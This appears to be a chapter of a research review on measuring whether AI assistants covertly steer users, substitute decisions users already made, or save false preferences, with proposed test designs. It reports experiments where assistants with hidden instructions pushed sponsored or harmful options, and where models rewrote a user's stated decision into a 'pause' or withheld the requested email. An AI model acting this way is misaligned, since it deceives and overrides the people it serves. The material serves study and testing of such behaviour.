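People are better at catching changes to opinions they hold strongly. In the first of the week-long experiments, participants had rated their confidence at 70 out of 100 for answers they later corrected and 56 for answers they let pass. In Argentina, government supporters were better at catching alterations about social programs and the distribution of wealth, while opposition voters were better at catching those about corruption. In the moral survey, detection also rose with strength of opinion, but participants still missed 31% of the reversals of answers at the ends of the scale.

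General political engagement protects people less reliably. It did not predict who corrected alterations in the Swedish election study, and political involvement did not predict this in the later Lund experiment. To learn which users are vulnerable, an assessor should therefore ask them, before any alteration, how strongly they feel about the particular decision rather than whether they care about the subject.

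The changes also tend not to spread far beyond the altered answer. Olson and colleagues found no effect on other items from the same questionnaire, or on life satisfaction or depression. The American voters' views of the candidates' competence did not change either. The main exception is the Swedish voting intentions. In that study, the experimenter had altered nearly seven answers per person and added them up into a political verdict just before asking about the vote.

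Even the Swedish study measured its outcome as a mark on a line. The researchers had to explain the trick before participants voted, so the study does not show whether anyone would have voted differently. A test of an assistant could come closer to real behavior by using a decision with modest stakes, such as which of two free subscriptions to keep, and checking a month later which one people renew.

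Such a test should also vary how often users encounter the false record. Participants in the political experiments saw each altered answer once, and much of the effect was gone within a week. Strandberg and colleagues expect that further arguments for the new position would have strengthened the effect. An assistant that has saved the wrong preference could repeat it in every conversation, and none of these experiments measured the effect of such repetition.

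## Testing whether an assistant steers users before they choose

When an assistant steers a user before he chooses, as when the gym's own assistant talks him into a suspension, the outcome matches his choice. He therefore has no mismatch to notice, as he could in principle after a swap. Similarly, a writer who accepts a suggested sentence has adopted it as his own.

A swap test can show that a person accepted an option he had just rejected. Testers can't detect steering in a single user this way, because nobody knows what that user would have chosen without the assistant. They therefore have to assign people at random to different assistants and compare how often each group chooses a given option. Good advice also changes choices, so a difference between groups counts as steering only if the assistant was pushing toward a target that the users had not set. In the experiments below, the researchers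 know the target because they wrote the assistant's instructions.

### Writing help

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) was the first demonstration with opinions on a public issue. The researchers asked 1,506 Americans to reply to an online post about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The rest had a writing assistant based on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, which suggested how to continue whenever they paused. Hidden instructions made the assistant argue to one group that social media is good for society and to the other that it is bad. These participants could accept a suggestion word by word or keep typing.

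People who wrote with an assistant were about twice as likely to argue its side as people who wrote alone. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the favorable assistant said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. The critical assistant moved opinion about as far in the other direction.

Participants wrote 63% of their sentences without any help and accepted only 11.5% whole from the assistant, so they were not simply pasting in text to finish sooner. Even the posts that people spent four to six minutes on leaned toward the assistant's side. Only 10% of people whose view the assistant supported, and 30% of those whose view it opposed, thought its suggestions were unbalanced.

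The experiment had two gaps. First, the researchers did not ask for opinions beforehand, because they worried that people would feel committed to their answers. They asked participants afterwards what they had thought before the task, but the assistant had affected those answers too. Nisbett and Wilson described the same problem with remembered opinions. Second, the people who wrote alone saw none of the assistant's arguments, so the shift could have come from reading the arguments rather than from writing with the assistant.

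Some of the same researchers, led by Sterling Williams-Ceci, closed both gaps in two experiments with 2,582 people, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the designs. In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing. One group wrote alone, GPT-3.5 gave another group suggestions that favored testing, and a third group read the assistant's arguments as a plain list before writing. On a five-point scale, people who received suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the assistant's position than people who wrote alone. The suggestions also had a stronger effect than the list.

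The list shows that the arguments alone do not explain the whole shift. But the list came before the writing, while the suggestions kept arriving during it. Because timing and repetition also differed, the list doesn't show that composing the text was what mattered.

The shift also appeared among the roughly 30% of participants who accepted none of the suggested words. Because these people selected themselves, they are not strictly comparable with the group that wrote alone. But Jakesch and colleagues found that people accept fewer suggestions when they disagree with them. If the same was true here, the people who accepted nothing were probably less favorable to testing from the start, and the comparison would understate the shift.

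The second experiment recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Some wrote with an assistant based on GPT-4 that favored one side. Their opinions shifted toward the assistant's position, while the opinions of those who wrote without it did not change. This is better evidence than the 2023 survey because it doesn't depend on people remembering what they used to think.

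According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, about three quarters of the people who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced." Most also denied that the assistant had influenced their thinking. The researchers warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others about it immediately afterwards. Neither reduced the shift, says Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*.

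Warnings worked much better against swaps, cutting the share that people missed by more than half in Vogel's online experiment. This may be because a warned participant in a swap test can check whether the face he is shown is the one he chose. A warned writer would have to work out what he would have thought without the suggestions, and he has no record of that. None of these experiments tests this explanation, and Williams-Ceci suspects that a warning might work if it appeared beside each biased suggestion.

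The researchers measured attitudes only in the short term. The half-point shift is also an average from tests with deliberately slanted suggestions, so we can infer little from it about how much an ordinary assistant, with a weaker and less consistent lean, would change anyone's attitudes.

### How suggestions shape an essay

To find out what goes on while people write, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, interviewed 19 people immediately after they had written with a slanted assistant. The interviewer replayed each session on the screen, stopped it when a suggestion appeared and asked what the writer had been thinking. The accounts followed a common sequence:

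1. The writer pauses to think. A suggestion appears within a second or two, and he reads it instead of finishing his thought.
2. He asks himself whether he agrees with it. Many people accepted anything that fitted roughly with their views or simply did not contradict them.
3. He puts the idea into his own words or adds an example from his own life.

One participant had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong." Others disliked a suggestion and argued against it, so they still wrote about its topic. Participants generally felt in control because they could reject or edit any sentence. But they could not choose which ideas the assistant suggested, and that matters most for people who form their views as they write.

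Bhat and colleagues also reanalyzed 1,291 writing sessions from the 2023 experiment, 462 of them without an assistant. People with an assistant took about 31% of their text from it but finished only about 7.5% sooner, which suggests reading suggestions took up much of the time they saved. The odds that a participant wrote about a topic were about four times as high if the assistant had suggested it at least once. For only the words participants typed themselves, the odds were 1.65 times as high.

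Those odds probably overstate the assistant's influence, because it continued whatever the participant had already written. Someone who began writing about addiction would receive suggestions about addiction. Comparing the randomly assigned groups avoids this problem and shows that the assistants did change what people wrote about. People with the critical assistant gave more of their essays to addiction, bullying and loneliness than people who wrote alone, while people with the favorable one gave more to keeping in touch with friends and family. How much each suggestion contributed is uncertain.

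An assessor who counts only the suggested text that users accept will miss some of the assistant's influence. Recording the topics users raise before the assistant suggests anything would give a better starting point.

### Shopping assistants

Shopping experiments end in a choice, whereas writing experiments usually measure an answer on a scale. In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection*, Werner, Soraperra and colleagues (2024) had 528 people in the United Kingdom chat for ten minutes with an assistant based on GPT-4 about two novels by Haruki Murakami, then say which one they would buy. The assistant had hidden instructions to favor one of the novels without lying.

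The researchers estimate that about 36% of participants would have switched novels if the assistant had favored the other one. This figure combines the pushes toward each book. The experiment had no neutral assistant, but compared with any neutral one, the two pushes would average half that, or 18 percentage points. Steering worked even on participants who noticed it. The researchers had told everyone that the assistant served a seller who preferred to sell some books over others, but 39% of participants still did not think it was trying to influence them.

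Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) ran a larger and more realistic test in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. They had 2,012 regular e-book readers in the United States each pick a book to keep from a catalog of about 5,500. For each participant, the program secretly designated a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and others talked to an assistant running on one of five models (Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, Qwen3 235b or DeepSeek v3.2).

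| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score | Change in share keeping the book after disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points |
| Assistant that showed sponsored books first but described all books neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Assistant with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% | About −5 points |
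| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
| Assistant with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% | About −5 points |

Because the program picked sponsored books at random, people choosing without influence would have taken one about 20% of the time. People using the search page did so only slightly more often. Moving from search to a chat made no reliable difference by itself, but the share who chose a sponsored book more than doubled when the models were instructed to persuade. The five models did not differ reliably.

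To measure detection, Salvi and colleagues first asked participants whether the system had seemed biased. Those who said yes then named the books they thought it had favored. Their score was the share of those books that were sponsored, and anyone who reported no bias scored zero. Most of the low scores came from participants who reported no bias. Only 22.3% reported bias when the assistant persuaded openly, and 14.6% did when it hid its intent. Participants who did report bias were usually right about which books the assistant favored.

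Hiding the intent roughly halved the detection score but also cut the share of people choosing a sponsored book by about 20 percentage points. That share was still 18 points higher than with search, so a company that cared about complaints might accept the drop.

The 35.1% score in the labeled condition can hardly be the share of participants able to see which books were sponsored, because the labels were on the screen. The researchers suggest that some participants may have read "Sponsored" without thinking of the assistant as biased. The effect of the labels on choices is also uncertain. The share of participants who chose a sponsored book was 61.2% without labels and 55.5% with them. This difference was not statistically significant, but the margin of error allows for a reduction of about 12 points. The two groups also took part in separate studies about two weeks apart. Labels may have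 weakened the effect somewhat, but they clearly did not remove it, since more than half of the participants who saw them still chose a sponsored book.

The assistants rarely lied. On average, they wrote 67 more words about a sponsored book than about an unsponsored one. They also matched the sponsored book to the user's tastes and attached caveats to the alternatives. Sales of sponsored books correlated most strongly with these caveats and with flat descriptions of the other books. The researchers did not vary the tactics separately, so they cannot say which caused the sales. Someone who checks only whether each sentence is true would pass most of these conversations, because much of the slant lies in how much the assistant says about each book.

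### Did participants still want the book?

After choosing a book, participants could keep it or take a dollar instead. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no reliable differences between conditions. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the same choice again. The share keeping the book fell by about five points in the three persuasion conditions and by 1.2 points with search. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the assistants had produced genuine conviction, because participants in the persuasion conditions kept their books as often as those whom nobody had tried to persuade.

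This conclusion goes further than the evidence. In every condition, most people preferred a dollar to a book from a catalog with an average price of $7.40, so the assistants influenced choices that people did not value highly. The five-point drop is also an average that includes people who had nothing to regret, since 39% of those with the openly persuading assistant had chosen an unsponsored book. If the whole drop came from the other 61%, it was about eight points among them. Assuming they had kept their books at the usual rate, roughly a quarter of those who first kept a sponsored book gave it up once they knew.

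A participant who wished he had picked another book also had no way to say so. If the sponsored novel was worth two dollars to him and the one he would otherwise have chosen was worth six, he would keep the sponsored novel both times. The researchers would have had to let him choose again from the catalog to find out whether he stood by the choice he was steered toward.

### An adviser with a hidden goal

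The book experiments show that assistants can redirect a choice between roughly equal options. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu et al., 2025) tested whether an assistant could move people toward an option that was worse for them. The 233 participants made hypothetical decisions about money, such as which fitness tracker to buy, or about emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. In the purchases, the harmful options were a product that was probably a scam, one that exceeded the budget, and a low-priced one with a hidden subscription.

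Participants rated all four options, talked to one of three assistants based on GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated the options again. The first, a neutral assistant, had instructions to help the user. The second had a hidden goal of promoting one of the harmful options, with a points system that rewarded success. The third had the same goal plus a list of manipulation tactics, such as flattery and false urgency. The table gives the share of decisions in which the participant's top choice changed for the worse or for the better.

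| | Neutral assistant | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money: changed to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Money: changed for the better | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional problems: changed to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional problems: changed for the better | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

(The paper's abstract gives 35.8% and 62.3% for harmful changes about money with the first two assistants, but its results and detailed tables give the figures above.)

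More than a quarter of decisions changed for the worse even with the neutral assistant, which was trying to help, so the hidden goal accounts for about 33 percentage points of the 61.4% that changed for the worse with the assistant that had one. The hidden goal also nearly eliminated the improvements that the neutral assistant produced. A user can therefore end up worse off even if he never changes his mind, because a better adviser would have talked him out of a bad first choice.

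Giving the assistant a list of tactics did not measurably increase the number of harmful changes. In these scenarios, at least, a developer who gives an assistant the wrong goal doesn't need to teach it how to manipulate people.

The experiment cannot show why 28.3% of the decisions about money got worse with the neutral assistant. The assistant may have given poor advice, or people may have rated the options differently the second time. A group that rated everything twice without talking to an assistant would have separated these explanations. The participants were also playing an imaginary user whose needs the researchers had written, so they may have had no strong wishes of their own to defend.

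About 13% of people in the money group mentioned signs of a hidden motive when the assistant had a goal but no tactics, and 29% did when it had a goal and tactics. Nobody did with the neutral assistant. The researchers never asked directly, so these figures come from open-ended comments and probably undercount the people who were suspicious. More than three quarters of participants in every group called their assistant helpful.

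### Measures for a steering test

A tester can combine these experiments, since each lacks something that another has. The tester should first record what users want, early enough before they meet the assistant that they don't feel bound by their answers. Where possible, the tester should also choose at random which option the assistant promotes to each user, as in the book experiment. If the assistant always promotes the most popular option, it is hard to separate the assistant's influence from the option's appeal.

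The test also needs two comparison groups. One should use a neutral assistant with the same model and interface, and talk to it for about as long, but this assistant should have no target to steer users toward. The difference between this group's choices and those of people using the assistant under test shows the effect of the target. The other group should have no assistant. It shows what users would choose by themselves, and can reveal an unintended lean in the supposedly neutral model. For writing help, a third group should read the same arguments as plain text.

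Suppose that 30% of the gym's members choose suspension over cancellation when they fill in a form, 35% do after talking to a neutral assistant, and 55% do after talking to the gym's assistant. The gym's target then accounts for 20 points of the increase, and using an assistant at all accounts for the other five. About 100 people per group would be enough to detect a 20-point difference reliably. Detecting a five-point difference would take nearly 1,500 per group, so a small test that finds no difference does not rule out mild steering. Mild steering could still affect many people if the assistant is popular.

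The detection question should come after the choice and before any disclosure. It is best to start with an open question about the conversation, then ask whether the assistant favored an option and, if so, which one. Users of the neutral assistant must answer too. If 15% of the members who used the gym's assistant say it favored suspension, but 6% of those who used the neutral assistant say the same, then only about 9% have shown that they noticed the steering. Werner and colleagues had no such comparison, because their assistant steered everyone.

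Finally, the tester should tell users what the assistant was doing and let them choose again from all the original options, each described briefly and even-handedly. Users of the neutral assistant should also get a truthful account of what theirs was doing and a second choice. Suppose the share choosing suspension falls from 55% to 47% with the gym's assistant and from 35% to 34% with the neutral one. The gap between the two groups has then narrowed from 20 points to 13.

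Those 13 points don't prove that users have come to prefer suspension. Some may be sticking to their first answer to avoid looking foolish, and others may have rejected suspension out of annoyance at the gym. The second choice does show how much of the effect disclosure can undo, which anyone deciding whether to require disclosure needs to know. Repeating the choice some weeks later, as in tests of a swap's lasting effects, would show whether the remaining effect fades.

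### Assistants that carry advertising

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on February 9, 2026. In October, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* gave totals of 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers. OpenAI says on its help pages that ads may appear on the Free and Go plans but not on Plus, Pro, Business, Enterprise or Edu accounts. It also says it does not show ads to accounts it identifies as belonging to people under 18.

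Google shows ads in its search engine's AI answers. *Ads In Google AI Answers Concentrate In Apparel & Electronics* (Southern, 2026) reports on a count of ads in Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode and in ChatGPT. In February 2026, Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI begins testing ads in ChatGPT for Free and Go users* reported that Google was not yet running ads in its separate Gemini assistant and that Anthropic was marketing its refusal to run them. Either policy may have changed since.

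An ad beside an answer is different from an assistant that argues for a product, so the 61.2% figure is not an estimate of the effect of ChatGPT's ads. OpenAI states that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers and are labeled and visually separate from them. It chooses ads based on the topic of the conversation, past chats and how the user has responded to earlier ads. If that description is accurate, the closest condition in the book experiment is the assistant that placed sponsored books first without promoting them. That assistant had no reliable advantage over search.

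A newer format comes closer to the persuading assistant. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of Sponsored Agents, which let users who click on an ad talk with a business-sponsored agent. Having clicked on an ad, these users have some warning, but participants in the labeled condition of the book experiment had a warning too, and most of them still chose a sponsored book.

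An outside tester could check part of OpenAI's statement that its answers are independent of ads. When ads launched, OpenAI let people on the Free plan turn them off in exchange for fewer daily messages. If that option is still available, a tester could set up matching free accounts, turn ads off on a random half, and ask both halves the same questions about products that advertisers are promoting. If the accounts with ads received answers favoring those products more often, that would contradict the statement. Equal results would be somewhat reassuring, but they would not rule out a bias that OpenAI had trained into the model, since it would appear on every account.

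## Testing whether an assistant can replace a choice already made

Replacing a choice the user has already stated leaves evidence that steering does not. If the gym member typed "cancel" and the assistant requested a suspension in the letter, anyone who has both texts can see the difference. A tester can therefore measure how often an assistant carries out a different decision from the one the user stated, and how often users don't object.

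### Sending the wrong letter

Yang measured the second rate in July 2026, in an experiment that closely resembles a swap test. Each of 360 American adults managed an imaginary $10,000 investment in a startup. They picked their three best reasons for supporting it, worked with an AI assistant on a letter recommending it to six potential investors, and sent the letter. Sixteen days later in the story, the lead investor withdrew $6,000. All participants then chose to withdraw completely, signed a statement explaining why, and told the assistant to write a cancellation letter.

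The assistant followed a script instead of using a live model. Yang had randomly assigned each participant to a group, which determined the assistant's next response.

| Assistant's response | People | Sent a cancellation letter | Sent a suspension letter | Named suspension as their intent afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the cancellation letter | 60 | 88.3% | 0% | 43.3% |
| Questioned the decision, citing the participant's top reason for investing | 62 | 46.8% | 0% | 64.5% |
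| Questioned the decision without citing the earlier conversation | 60 | 55.0% | 0% | 56.7% |
| Asked whether the participant wanted its view first | 61 | 60.7% | 0% | 57.4% |
| Openly resisted, citing the earlier conversation | 57 | 59.6% | 0% | 59.6% |
| Wrote a suspension letter without mentioning the change | 60 | 11.7% | 75.0% | 70.0% |

The suspension letter, which kept the investment pending, appeared in full in the chat. Participants could send it, hold it or ask for changes, but they could not edit it themselves. Those who objected that it should announce an exit got one that did, while those who asked only for different wording got a reworded suspension letter.

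In this group, 52 of the 60 people sent a letter, compared with 53 of 60 when the assistant obeyed, but 45 of the 52 sent the wrong one. Seven people got the letter corrected and eight sent nothing, so between 12% and 25% of the group stopped the substitution. The range is wide because the eight may have sent nothing for other reasons, as seven people did when the assistant obeyed.

Participants didn't feel the assistant had interfered. On a seven-point scale, they rated it 2.57 for questioning their decision, almost the same as the obedient assistant's 2.52. The assistants that objected or asked permission scored between 4.02 and 5.00. Participants' confidence in their decision did not differ reliably between the groups.

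When assistants resisted openly, by contrast, fewer people sent a letter, but every letter they sent was correct. Extra effort may explain some of the drop, since these assistants wrote nothing until the participant repeated the instruction or, in one group, chose to go ahead.

Yang excluded 125 of the 485 people who finished, because a problem with the platform coincided with unusually short completion times. The exclusions do not explain the result, since with everyone included, 87.5% of the substitution group sent a letter and 11.2% sent a correct one.

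### Why people sent it

Yang asked participants what they finally intended only after they had sent the letter. Of the 45 who sent the suspension letter, 34 named suspension and 11 named cancellation. The other groups show why these answers don't establish that 34 people had changed their minds and 11 had been fooled.

Even when the assistant obeyed, 26 of 60 people named suspension afterwards. At that rate, about 19 or 20 of the 45 people who sent a suspension letter would have named suspension whatever the letter contained. At most seven of the 26 had sent nothing, so at least 19 had just sent a cancellation letter. The letter and the stated intent therefore differed for at least 36% of the 53 people who sent the correct letter, compared with 24% of the 45 who sent the wrong one. This makes the 11 people who sent a suspension letter and named cancellation weak evidence of deception.

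Many participants were evidently not strongly committed to their decision. The money was imaginary, and all 360 people made the same choice, probably because the story led them to it.

People whose assistant made the substitution said they wanted suspension 27 percentage points more often than people with the obedient assistant. But the assistant that argued from the participant's own reasons also raised the figure, by 21 points, and the difference between substitution and the more neutral challenge was not statistically significant. Yang acknowledges that the data cannot show whether people noticed the change before sending, accepted it without a separate decision, or revised their account afterwards.

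A new experiment could separate the main explanations with a few more measures.

| Possible explanation | Added measure | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| They misread the letter | Just before sending, ask a random half what the letter will do | They answer that it cancels the investment |
| They didn't care which letter went out | Before the letter appears, ask how much the difference matters, and attach a real cost to the wrong outcome | Substitutions pass mostly among people who rated it unimportant, and less often when the cost is real |
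| They changed their minds | Show another group both letters, clearly labeled, and let them choose | About as many choose suspension openly as send it after a substitution |
| They noticed but deferred to the assistant | After sending, show the instruction beside the letter and ask what they thought at the time | They describe the difference and say they assumed the assistant had a reason |

Only half the participants should get the question before sending, because it will make some of them check the letter. If 30% of people chose suspension when they saw both letters but 75% sent the suspension letter after a substitution, a change of mind could not easily explain the 45-point difference. Some participants should also decide to suspend and then receive a cancellation letter, in case suspension is the more attractive option. Yang similarly proposes comparing an alternative that the assistant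 offers separately with one that it embeds in the letter or asks the user to confirm.

### Whether assistants do this without a script

Yang had six models talk with a simulated user. In one scenario, a founder spent ten turns discussing whether to take a company public, decided to keep it private, and asked for an email telling the board. The model wrote that email in only nine of 90 runs. In 45 it withheld the email, and in 36 it wrote one that presented the decision as a pause or a delay. GPT-5.4 misrepresented the decision this way in 13 of its 15 runs and Gemini 3.1-Pro in 11. Claude Sonnet 4.6 withheld the email in all 15 of its runs.

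In another scenario, an executive discussed at length whether to bring back an employee, then changed their mind. The models wrote 197 of the 270 letters requested, and 71 of those contained changes the user had not asked for. Most of these changes softened the message, for instance by adding an apology, and left the decision intact. When five of the models received the same requests in a new conversation, they wrote all 130 letters. A tester who tries only single instructions in a fresh chat could therefore miss the problem.

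The 36 substitutions in 90 runs do not show how often substitution happens in ordinary use, because Yang designed the instruction to conflict with the earlier conversation, repeated a single history 15 times per model, and used models that now have successors. A tester also cannot multiply this rate by the share of people who sent the suspension letter (75%), because the two figures come from different tasks. Combining them would require measuring both rates for the same assistant and the same kind of decision.

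### A chat compared with the card trick

Several features of a chat make a substitution easier to catch than a swapped photograph, and others make it harder.

| Feature | Card trick | Chat | Where detection should be easier |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original choice | Hidden face down | Usually still on the screen | Chat |
| Delay before the outcome | About two seconds | Seconds for a draft, possibly months for a saved preference | Card trick, unless the user rereads the chat |
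| Amount to inspect | One face | Anything from a line to many pages | Card trick, for long texts |
| Attention to the outcome | The participant has to look at it and discuss it | The user may skim it | Card trick |
| Trust | In an experimenter, during one session | In a tool that may have been right many times | Uncertain |
| Effort of objecting | Contradicting a person face to face | Typing a sentence | Chat |
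| Control of the record | The experimenter holds the cards | The company stores it, but users can often inspect it | Chat, if the user looks |

A visible transcript helps people detect a replaced choice only if they compare what they asked for with what the assistant wrote. Yang's participants gave their instruction and read the letter in the same session, and three quarters still sent the wrong letter.

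Length makes that comparison harder. *AI-Resilient Interfaces* (Glassman, Gu and Kummerfeld, 2024) argues that readers can catch an omission or a misleading rewording in a summary only if they also read or remember the source, which defeats much of the purpose of a summary. The paper gives examples but no experiment. Wu has swapped longer AI-written answers in a test with 50 people, but that test belongs with the evidence on preference labels.

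Trust can form quickly. In *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), people briefly tried a tool for reviewing research literature that required them to confirm its work at set points. Even so, 22 of 63 reported high trust in its summaries without further checking. Their questionnaire answers don't show that they would have missed an error.

Delay may matter most, because it weakens the user's memory of what they wanted. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) had 184 people think up ideas and write a sentence about each, sometimes alone and sometimes with a chatbot. A week later, participants tried to recall which ideas and sentences they had produced without help. The odds of attributing an idea correctly were 95% lower than for work done entirely alone when the chatbot had supplied the idea and the person had written the sentence, and 86% lower when the roles were reversed.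 People also overestimated their accuracy. The researchers did not alter anyone's decisions, but their result is a good reason not to rely on users' memories of who suggested what.

### Drafts and summaries

An assistant can change a writer's message while editing the text. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) gave three models 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written before ChatGPT existed, along with an expert's comments on each. One student had concluded that the perks did not outweigh the cons, so America was perhaps not ready for such cars. Claude Haiku, told to fix only the grammar, reversed the comparison to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits." It kept the conclusion that America was not ready, but made it conditional on finding a way to introduce the cars efficiently.

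Abdulhai and colleagues report that models frequently changed conclusions even in grammar edits. However, they mainly measured how far an essay's wording and overall meaning shifted, not how many decisions were reversed. The expert comments may also have prompted some substantive changes, although the shifts were larger without them.

The same researchers had 100 people write about whether money leads to happiness, 55 of them with a chatbot available. Those who relied on it heavily found their essays less creative and less in their own voice, yet they were about as satisfied as people who wrote alone. These users chose how much to rely on the chatbot, so the comparison can't isolate its effect. Still, it suggests that satisfaction ratings can fail to reflect a change that users can describe when asked.

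Medicine offers evidence on whether people correct faulty drafts before sending them. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarizes a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, in which 20 primary care physicians handled 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained planted errors. According to Epocrates, 13 to 15 of the physicians failed to deal with them adequately, and Medical Economics reports that all but one sent at least one faulty reply. The errors were medical, though, and none reversed a decision the physician had just stated.

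People may be more careful in real practice. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in live pilots seldom used AI drafts and nearly always edited the ones they sent. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in health care, cites evidence that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. It adds that omissions may be especially hard to spot, so a tester should include summaries that leave out a decision as well as ones that misstate it.

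### Checking letters with another model

A tester with thousands of drafts will probably want a model to compare them with the instructions, but such a check can fail. In *Same Change, Different Meaning*, Kaliutau (2026) made one small change of meaning in each of 80 passages, such as replacing "roughly" with "exactly." Four models judged whether the meaning had stayed the same, once with the rest of the passage unchanged and once with all of it reworded.

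DeepSeek V4 Flash wrongly approved 12 of 73 passages when only the planted words differed, but 60 of 77 when the rest of the passage was reworded too. In one case, it described a "minor 'often' to 'always' shift" but still approved the passage. Across the four models, the rate of wrong approvals rose by 23 to 60 percentage points. Some of this increase may come from other changes in meaning accidentally introduced by the rewording.

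A checklist of things to compare, such as certainty, frequency and negation, reduced DeepSeek's wrong approvals to one in 78. Gemma 4 31B still wrongly approved 19 of 80 with the checklist. Kaliutau did not measure how often the checklist makes a model reject a good paraphrase.

Replacing "cancel" with "suspend" is a larger change than most of these, so a model may catch it more easily. A specific question, such as whether the letter ends the membership, is still likely to work better than asking whether the letter matches the request. The tester should also include letters with known substitutions and correct letters in varied wording, to measure how often the checker misses a substitution or raises a false alarm.

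### Preferences saved for later

Assistants that remember users across conversations can record a preference the user never stated. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, analyzed 2,050 memory entries from the ChatGPT histories of 80 people. Users had explicitly asked for only 4% of the entries. A model compared the entries with each user's history and classified 77% as restating or paraphrasing what the user had written, 14% as following logically from it, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported.

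One user asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT saved the entry "User likes Nirvana." That is a reasonable guess, but it records a request as an established preference. Some unsupported entries may also have been accurate, because the judge could not see users' uploaded files. The 65 people with entries averaged about 32 each, so at these rates a typical user would have about three with weak or no support.

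Models make many more unsupported claims about a person when the task calls for guessing. In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) gave 12 models three facts about a fictional person and asked for things like a gift idea or a description of the person's apartment. Depending on the model, 35% to 49% of the claims about the person were based on stereotypes or had no basis at all. Describing an apartment from three facts requires inventing something, so these figures do not show how often a memory feature saves false preferences.

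In a smaller trial over eight rounds of conversation, most of the models kept adding inferred traits to their notes. The five that accumulated them fastest removed only 0.4% to 5% of them. But the trial used two fictional people, and the models were instructed to preserve earlier entries.

An assistant's saved record of a user's views can also be incomplete. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025), an audit of ChatGPT, found that the assistant saved one user's support for abortion rights after eight prompts but had not saved another user's opposition to diversity programs after 20. It saved that view only after the researchers told it to remember.

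Some users do notice wrong entries. *Before Bringing It Up* (2026) reports interviews about AI companions in which one person objected that the AI had decided they wanted a listener rather than guidance, and another complained that it always treated them as introverted. Interviewees can only report errors they noticed. Dash and colleagues did not test whether users would catch a wrong entry, and Sun and colleagues' study had no human users.

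A tester could recruit volunteers who give general consent to deception, have them tell an assistant several decisions, and then alter one of each person's saved decisions. A week later, the assistant would rely on the altered entry, and the tester would record who objects then and who finds the change only when asked to review the whole list. The tester should separately count entries that were accurate but are now out of date, because the user did once choose them.

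### False memories from a conversation

A wrong restatement might also change what the user remembers deciding. Experiments show that conversation with a chatbot can distort memory, although they tested memories of a video and an article rather than of a decision.

Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues showed 200 people a silent video of an armed robbery in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024). Some then answered 25 questions, five of which contained false details, such as a car the robbers never had. They answered in a survey, to a scripted chatbot, or to a chatbot built on a language model, which agreed with their answers and elaborated on them. A control group got no such questions. The table shows how many of the five false details people later accepted, on average.

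| | Minutes later | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| No misleading questions | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Chatbot that agreed and elaborated | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The false memories from the last chatbot did not fade after a week, but the control group made more mistakes by then, which narrowed the gap between the two groups from about 26 points to 16. The scripted chatbot did not differ reliably from the survey at first, so the agreement and elaboration probably mattered more than the chat format.

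In *Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025), 180 people read an article. Those who then discussed it with a misleading chatbot had more false recollections than those who read a misleading summary. PsyPost notes that the researchers tested memory only right afterward and used material with no personal relevance.

People may remember their own decisions better than the details of a stranger's robbery, and a chat usually leaves a transcript that they can check. But after just 15 minutes, people shown swapped faces often misremembered which one they had chosen. Researchers still need to test whether an assistant's false restatement has the same effect on a real decision. The assistant could restate one group's decisions correctly and another's incorrectly. A week later, both groups would say what they had decided, first from memory and then with the transcript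 in front of them.

### Purchases on the user's behalf

If an assistant can pay without asking, a user who delegates a purchase has no chance to check the final choice before the assistant buys it. The book experiment by Salvi and colleagues does not cover this case, because its participants picked the book themselves after the assistant had steered them.

A test of substitution would start with a written order that specifies the product, the maximum price and any acceptable alternatives. The tester would then compare the order with what the assistant bought. Some mismatches will be innocent, such as when the product is out of stock, so the tester should record whether the user had allowed alternatives and whether the assistant told the user about the change before paying.

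Researchers should count users' objections when they confirm the order, when it is delivered, and when they next review their spending. A person who notices a different coffee machine when he opens the box has detected the substitution, but he still has to return it. With a subscription, there is no box to open, so he may not notice until the second payment.

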